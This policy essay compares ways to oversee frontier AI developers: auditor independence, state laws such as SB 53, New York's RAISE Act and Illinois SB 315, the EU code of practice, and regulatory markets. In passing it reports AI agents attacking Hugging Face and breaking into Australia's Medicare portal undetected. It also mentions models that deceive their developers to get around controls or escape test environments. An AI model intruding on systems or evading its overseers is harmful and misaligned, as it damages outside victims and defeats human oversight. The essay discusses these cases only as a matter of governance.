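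Chemical companies suffered from one another's accidents, but this shared harm wasn't enough to make Responsible Care, their self-regulation program, work either. It did little because its members had weak means of finding and punishing those that fell short. *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) counts free-riding among the main challenges for such schemes.

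Complete financial independence may matter less than it seems, since the nuclear industry pays its own inspectors. But the industry did not let each company choose or employ its inspector. The cases can't show how much any single condition contributed, because nuclear power had nearly all of them at once.

### How frontier AI compares

As of December 2026, no US federal agency has a general power to examine a frontier AI model and block its release. California and the EU have binding rules, but no public body has a record of stopping models as the NRC has stopped reactors. The White House accord's auditors will report to each company's board, so bad findings could stay inside the company, as they did at Boeing.

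AI developers suffer somewhat from one another's failures. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, members of Congress introduced a bill that would cover OpenAI's rivals too. But an accident at one developer can also send its customers to another. Nuclear operators rarely stood to gain customers this way because, as King and Lenox note, government regulation reduced competition among them. AI companies also have no equivalent of the Price-Anderson Act, which makes nuclear operators share the cost of one another's disasters.

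The accord's way of paying auditors is closer to PIP's than to INPO's, because each company hires its own auditor. Developers could instead pay into a joint fund that assigns their auditors. That would prevent a company from rewarding a lenient auditor, though a fund run entirely by the developers might still be lenient with all of them.

A company that left the accord or was expelled from it would lose some goodwill in Washington but could go on selling its models. Exclusion from INPO is serious because insurers care about membership, but AI has no insurer or licensing office that plays this role. Developers would also worry about the legality of punishing one another. King and Lenox partly blame antitrust rules for Responsible Care's weak penalties, and AI companies already cite the same rules as an obstacle to joint safety work.

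### Where the analogy breaks

The small number of frontier developers should make cooperation easier, since each can see what the others do, but it makes independent inspection harder. An auditor with five equal clients loses 20% of its income if one leaves, compared with 2% for an auditor with 50. Few people outside the leading companies know how to examine a frontier model, and many of those who do have worked for one of them or may want to. INPO, by contrast, could staff its teams with experienced operators from dozens of plants that weren't competing for customers.

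AI also changes much faster than reactors do. An inspector can return to the same reactor for decades, but developers replace their best models within months and alter them in between. Even in aviation, where designs change slowly, a regulator can miss an important change. In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the aircraft's tail at low speed. Hours later Boeing got the FAA's permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the officials who agreed didn't learn of the redesign until after the first crash. Similarly, an AI auditor who approves a model in January may know little about the version on sale in March.

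Inspectors in the older industries could also test directly for the hazards that concerned them. A laboratory can identify industrial silicone, and a chemical plant can weigh the chemicals it releases. No comparable test shows that an AI model is safe. Anthropic cited ambiguous test results as one reason for rewriting its safety policy in February 2026. Until better tests exist, auditors will mostly have to check whether a company follows its own procedures, which is what Responsible Care asked of its members. A company could pass such an audit every year without its models becoming any safer.

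Finally, the harm from AI may fall almost entirely on outsiders. A power company whose reactor melts down loses the reactor, and everyone soon knows about it. When an OpenAI agent got into Australia's Medicare portal, OpenAI's systems kept running, and for weeks neither the company nor the Australian government noticed. Other developers could hardly have pressured OpenAI over a breach nobody had found.

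## Can the law make both sides pay their share?

In the older industries, outside checks worked best when someone with the power to stop an activity learned what the inspectors knew. Legal scholars have designed several ways to do this without the state doing all the inspecting. Companies would still do and pay for most of the safety work, but officials would have to approve it, test it, or license the people who check it. Parts of these designs are now law in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union.

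### Enforced self-regulation

The Australian criminologist John Braithwaite proposed this design in a 1982 article, *Enforced Self-Regulation*. It has five steps:

1. The government requires each company to write safety rules that fit its own operations.
2. A public agency approves the rules or sends them back as too weak, after outside groups have had a chance to comment.
3. The company sets up its own inspection team, whose head must tell the agency whenever managers overrule the team.
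4. The agency audits the inspection team and prosecutes companies that undermine it.
5. A company that breaks its approved rules breaks the law.

Under Braithwaite's plan, each company pays to write its own rules and inspect itself. The agency has to read and judge a different rulebook for every company, which Braithwaite counted among the plan's weaknesses. A company can shirk by writing rules so loose that it could hardly break them, and an agency with too few staff can approve them without reading them.

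Braithwaite and the American lawyer and economist Ian Ayres added a theory of punishment in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). A regulator should start with persuasion and, if the company keeps refusing to comply, move up through warnings, fines and criminal charges to revoking its licence. Suppose a company gains 10 by breaking a rule. A fine of 1 won't stop it, but if ignoring the fine brings a one-in-five chance of a suspension that would cost 100, breaking the rule costs at least 20 on average, so the company obeys. As long as companies believe the threat, the regulator seldom has to suspend anyone. Ayres and Braithwaite also wanted public interest groups to see what the regulator sees, because a regulator left alone with an industry may become too friendly with it.

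### Frameworks as law in three states

California, New York and Illinois have made companies write their own rules and can punish them for breaking those rules. None of the three has clearly given an agency the power to reject rules that are too weak.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor signed | September 2025 | December 2025, final version March 2026 | July 2026 |
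| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits January 2028 |
| Who checks the framework | Nobody in advance | A new state office receives filings and can make rules | An auditor the company hires |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Who enforces | Attorney General | The new office and the Attorney General | Attorney General |

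*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a guide by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, notes that the Illinois act closely follows the definitions and thresholds of the other two laws. The main duties in SB 53 (text in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) fall on developers that have used more than 10^26 calculations to train a model and earned over $500 million in the previous year. The count includes later fine-tuning, so a company can't stay under the threshold by splitting the training into stages.

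Each of these developers must publish a framework describing how it "approaches" ten subjects, including the capability levels that call for safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the protection of model weights and the risks of using a model inside the company. When a developer releases a model, it must also summarise the risk assessments that its framework required. The Attorney General can sue a developer that fails to publish a compliant framework or doesn't follow it.

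This lets the state object when a framework omits a required subject, but hardly when it covers one weakly. A company can cover a subject by promising to "review risks regularly and take appropriate steps," which a court could not easily enforce. If the company writes a precise rule instead, it gives the Attorney General something to sue over, so Anthropic's thin compliance document is what one would expect. Under Braithwaite's scheme, the agency could have sent that document back.

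The duty to report accidents is narrow as well. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if lives are in danger. Most of the law's definition requires death, injury or catastrophic harm, which means more than 50 casualties or over $1 billion in damage. The rest covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. OpenAI's break-in at Australia's Medicare portal probably fits none of these categories, so the company's 30 days of silence would probably have been lawful in its home state.

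Late changes made SB 53 less strict. According to a California Legislature analysis, they limited some types of incident to those causing actual harm, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and took companies' assessments of internal risks out of public view. Developers now send summaries of those assessments confidentially to the state's Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The office must review incident reports, but no agency is responsible for judging frameworks. In its analysis of an earlier version, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called the bill "very light-touch".

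New York's lawmakers made similar concessions. The original RAISE Act would have let the Attorney General read a company's full safety protocol, including the parts withheld from the public, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The original penalties were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The final act requires the same frameworks and reports as California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

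Unlike California, New York created a supervisor with its own source of money. The new office sits in the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers, and has broad power to make rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Large developers must register with the department, share the cost of administering the disclosure rules, and report critical incidents within 72 hours (Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*). If the office cost $10 million a year, an invented figure, and five developers split it evenly, each would pay $2 million, twice the maximum fine for a first violation.

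The levy lets New York hire experts without asking taxpayers for money, which removes one of the state's excuses for not doing its share. Earlier models suggested that companies might respond to such a levy by cutting their own testing. Their duty to follow a published framework limits such cuts only where the framework is specific about testing. New York could still shirk by collecting filings and never using its power to make stricter rules.

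The Illinois law adds a requirement for a yearly audit by an outside firm. Cooley (2026), another law firm, describes this as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to showing that its processes work. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI stayed out of the technology industry's campaign against the bill. New York's legislature had also passed an audit requirement, but lawmakers removed it during months of negotiations in which the industry had a lot of influence.

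The Illinois auditors check whether a company follows its own framework, so a company with a vague one can pass easily. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the audits don't start until January 2028. According to Wilson Sonsini (2026), the framework duties also belong to this later stage. Capitol News Illinois reported that Governor JB Pritzker said the alternative was to let a few companies "push the costs and detriment onto ordinary people". His law makes companies pay for the audits, but it leaves the state few experts of its own to judge the audits' quality.

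### Has California enforced its law?

Of the three laws, only California's is in force. The first public accusation under it came in September 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one on the danger of losing control of a model. Forlini (2026) reported the claim in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. No court has tested it. Three weeks before the accusation, OpenAI had asked California to strengthen the same law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

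Two months later, on 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta brought the state's own case against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, arguing that the company knowingly tested dangerous models without enough safeguards and misled the public about them. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) and the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describe claims of public nuisance and unfair business practices, which rest on older, more general law than SB 53. Bonta wants a judge to order changes at the company and make it give up profits from the risky conduct. Those remedies could cost OpenAI far more than $1 million.

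The suit therefore supplies a higher rung on Ayres and Braithwaite's ladder. SB 53 lacks that rung but leaves room for it by preserving duties under other laws. Bonta's office said the public "should not be forced to bear the cost of protecting themselves" from OpenAI's experiments (California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026)). OpenAI replied that it had worked constructively with Bonta's office and that the state was singling it out for a problem every major AI company has found.

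A lawsuit is a slow way to get information, though. Bonta opened his investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of the month. The complaint says OpenAI answered with little more than public material and redacted messages, according to a CyberScoop report relayed by The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). SB 53 gives inspectors no right to enter a laboratory before something goes wrong, so the state had to wait until after the attack to ask questions. It has begun to build its own knowledge. In February, Bonta was "beefing up" his office's expertise on AI, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*.

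### Co-regulation in the European Union

In co-regulation, the law sets the duties, and industry and officials together write the detailed code for meeting them. The EU's AI Act works this way for general-purpose models. All developers of these models must document them, and those whose models could cause "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Regardless of the company's revenue, the Act presumes that a model could cause systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's threshold.

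The duties took effect in August 2025. Independent experts had drafted the code over the previous year, with comments from around a thousand participants, including companies, academics and campaign groups. A company can comply with the Act without signing the code, but can then expect more questions from the European Commission, the EU's executive.

Some two dozen companies signed that summer, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, Microsoft, IBM and Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not those on transparency and copyright. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta still had to comply with the Act itself, and that legal obligation is the main difference between this arrangement and the Seoul promises.

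Under the code's safety chapter, a developer writes a framework, sends it to the Commission's AI Office, and reports on each new model around the time it goes on sale. Signatories still decide how much risk is acceptable, so the code partly shares the weakness of the American laws. But the AI Office sees more than the public does. Mistral, for example, could meet some of its obligations by sending the office documents it never publishes in full, which might explain why outside reviewers found so little.

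Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself or hire experts to do so, order a developer to reduce a risk, and take a model off the European market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of $20 billion, 3% is $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum fine for one violation.

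Four months is too short for a contested case to go from a first document request to a fine. These requests don't have to be public, so a lack of public news wouldn't mean the office was idle. Developers of models on sale before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply.

The Act gives the Commission nearly everything Ayres and Braithwaite wanted at the top of the ladder, but the Commission needs officials who can read a model report critically and repeat some of its tests. It could shirk by accepting whatever developers send, perhaps to avoid a trade dispute with Washington. Developers could shirk by sending long reports that reveal little, or by keeping a dangerous model out of Europe while using it at home. The duties generally depend on putting a model on the EU market, so the Act is harder to apply to an experiment like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack. SB 53 handles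 such cases better because its frameworks must cover models that a company uses only internally.

### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, start from the worry that governments can't hire enough experts to keep up with AI. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023) they propose that private firms compete to do the regulating:

1. The government decides what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
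2. It licenses private regulators that can show their methods will achieve those outcomes.
3. Every company covered by the law has to buy the services of a licensed regulator, but can choose which.
4. The private regulator writes the detailed rules and inspects its clients.
5. The government checks whether the outcomes are being met and withdraws licences from regulators that fail.

AI companies pay private regulators fees for inspection, and the state pays to license the regulators and check their results. The regulators can offer higher salaries than a ministry can, and they profit from inventing cheaper or better tests.

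The scheme's main difficulty is measuring those results. A government can count car crashes, but the worst outcomes of AI are rare or have never happened. Suppose it accepts a risk of one catastrophe per developer every thousand years and there are five developers. If private regulators kept the risk at exactly that level, the first catastrophe would come after 200 years on average. Officials would have to judge private regulators by warning signs instead, such as how often models escape their test environments. Choosing those signs takes much of the technical knowledge that the scheme was supposed to let the government do without.

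The other danger is that private regulators compete by being lenient. Suppose one licensed firm's inspection delays a new model by a month and another's by a day. A developer racing its rivals will pick the second. The strict firm then loses clients until it relaxes its methods or closes. Hadfield and Clark propose that the government take away the lenient firm's licence, so that firms could compete only on how cheaply they met the standard. This works only if the government can find out which firms are lenient.

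In *Both Eyes Open* (2023), Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han modelled how a government should pay private regulators. They warn that paying a bounty for each unsafe company a regulator catches easily fails, because companies learn how careful their regulator is and cut corners only if it is careless.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. A careful inspection costs the regulator 1, a careless one costs nothing and catches nothing, and the government's payment is 5. The table shows what a regulator earns once companies have adjusted to it.

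| | Paid only for catching a violation | Paid unless the government finds a violation it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Careful regulator | −1 | 4 |
| Careless regulator | 0 | 5 if nobody finds out, 0 if the government does |

Under the bounty, a careful regulator loses money because its good work keeps clients in line, leaving it no violations to catch. Bova and colleagues recommend the method in the last column, which they call vigilant incentives. Under this method, a careful regulator earns a steady 4.

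A careless private regulator earns 5 minus 5 times the chance that the government notices its failure. A careful one earns 4, so care is more profitable only if that chance is above 20%. If being caught also meant losing a licence worth 15, the careless regulator would stand to lose 20 in total, and the threshold would fall to 5%. The chance of being caught still can't be zero, because even the best way of paying private regulators depends on the government finding some of the violations they miss.

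### California's optional version

California came close to setting up a regulatory market for AI through a bill, SB 813. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a record of the bill's successive drafts, shows that it would originally have let the Attorney General license private organisations, for three years at a time, to certify AI models as safe and withdraw certificates. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer took reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. An organisation called Fathom sponsored the bill (California Senate Rules Committee, 2026).

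That presumption was the companies' reason to buy a certificate, but it was also the most dangerous part of the draft, because a developer could have paid a lenient certifier for protection against claims by people its model harmed. Lawmakers dropped the certificates and the presumption. Later drafts would have created a state safety commission, and an Assembly analysis describes a draft under which the state would have published an "advanced safety standard" for models that went well beyond the legal minimum. Lawmakers dropped those parts too.

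Newsom signed what remained of SB 813, along with AB 1405, on 9 September 2026, the day OpenAI announced its support for both bills. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to write criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. The agency must also write procedures for suspending them. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the arrangement voluntary and says California is acting because Washington is "unable or unwilling" to.

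Unlike Hadfield and Clark's market, the law doesn't require developers to hire verifiers, and the state sets no outcome for AI systems to meet. The law also doesn't let verifiers make rules for their clients or punish them. An audit counts as relevant evidence if someone sues the developer, but it doesn't settle the case. A careful developer might hire a verifier to reassure customers and juries, but because hiring one is voluntary, careless developers can avoid being audited.

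AB 1405 regulates the auditors themselves, and its requirements are more detailed. From January 2029, nobody may sell an audit of whether an AI company's controls comply with state law without registering with the agency. Auditors have to avoid conflicts of interest, can't review their own work, and must keep their records for ten years. Anyone can report an auditor for misconduct, and the agency can remove them from the register. The registration fees can cover the agency's costs, so auditors, and probably their clients, will pay for the scheme.

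The auditor gives its report to the company, and the law doesn't require publication. An earlier draft, also in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for a year after an audit. The final law only bars them from seeking or accepting one during the audit. Auditors must follow recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", but such standards may be limited for frontier models.

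Both laws allow a company to pay its own assessor. SB 813 forbids payments that depend on the result, which rules out the crudest form of bribery, but a verifier that wants to be hired again still has a reason to please its client.

### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

Researchers have tested how much it matters who chooses and pays an auditor, though in a very different industry. The Indian state of Gujarat requires heavily polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The factories chose and paid these auditors themselves. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for some factories but not others.

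They divided 473 factories at random into two groups. One group kept the old system. In the other:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, so it could no longer choose a lenient one.
- A central fund paid auditors a fixed fee, so they didn't depend on the factory for money.
- Independent technicians repeated a random sample of about a fifth of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

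Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories broke the limit for airborne particles. When the researchers took their own measurements, they found that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, as if auditors had picked a number that would pass.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. The factories responded by cutting their pollution moderately, by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear because the regulator kept its heaviest penalties for extreme violations. Honest reports therefore reduced pollution mainly where factories expected the state to act on them.

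The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't fully separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and repeated measurements. A chimney reading is also easier to repeat than a test of an AI model, which can behave differently each time, so an honest auditor and an honest checker may disagree. Gujarat had enough auditors for random assignment to make sense, but there are so few qualified AI auditors, many of them tied to the developers, that random assignment won't remove the conflict of interest.

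Still, the new American systems look uncomfortably like the old Gujarat one. Illinois developers and the companies that signed the White House accord will hire their own auditors, and California lets verifiers take money from the companies they assess. The parts of a better system already exist separately. New York's new office will collect money from developers, so an office like it could run a joint audit fund and choose the auditors. A public body such as CAISI could then repeat some of the tests.

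### What each design needs

| Design | From the state | From companies | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced self-regulation | Staff to read every framework, expertise to spot weak ones, and the will to reject them and raise penalties | Specific rules and inspectors who can report managers | The state checks only that a framework exists |
| Co-regulation | Officials who can negotiate a code and test models, and the will to fine a company or withdraw a model | Full reports on each model and access for evaluators | Companies send paper and officials file it |
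| Regulatory market | Outcomes it can measure, staff to check private regulators, and the will to revoke licences | Fees, access and incident data | Companies pick the most lenient regulator |

Each of these schemes moves costs from the state to companies, which can be fair because companies create the risk. But the state's own work doesn't shrink by the same proportion. Suppose five developers each release four models a year and every model needs 50 safety tests, for a total of 1,000. If private auditors run them all and a public agency repeats a fifth, as the technicians did in Gujarat, the agency runs 200. That takes far fewer hours than running all 1,000, but the agency still needs people who know how to run the tests, computers to run them on and access to the models.

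Safety rules give less protection when a government has no officials who can judge the results. In California, a developer's framework has to explain how it incorporates industry best practice, which the leading developers largely define. Auditors will apply recognised industry standards where those exist, and the working groups that help the state identify standards must include engineers from competing AI companies. These steps sound reasonable because people in the industry know the most about AI, but without officials who can judge the result, the state is deferring to auditors who have deferred to the companies.

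Political will is harder to write into a law than staffing. Legislators can give an agency a budget that doesn't depend on yearly votes, as New York has partly done, and can let citizens report misconduct, as California will. They can also set deadlines for the state. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised yearly summary of the critical incidents it has reviewed. If the first summary lists very few, after a year in which OpenAI alone told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, legislators will have a reason to widen the definition of an incident. They would also have to be willing to act on it against companies that bring the state a great deal of tax revenue.
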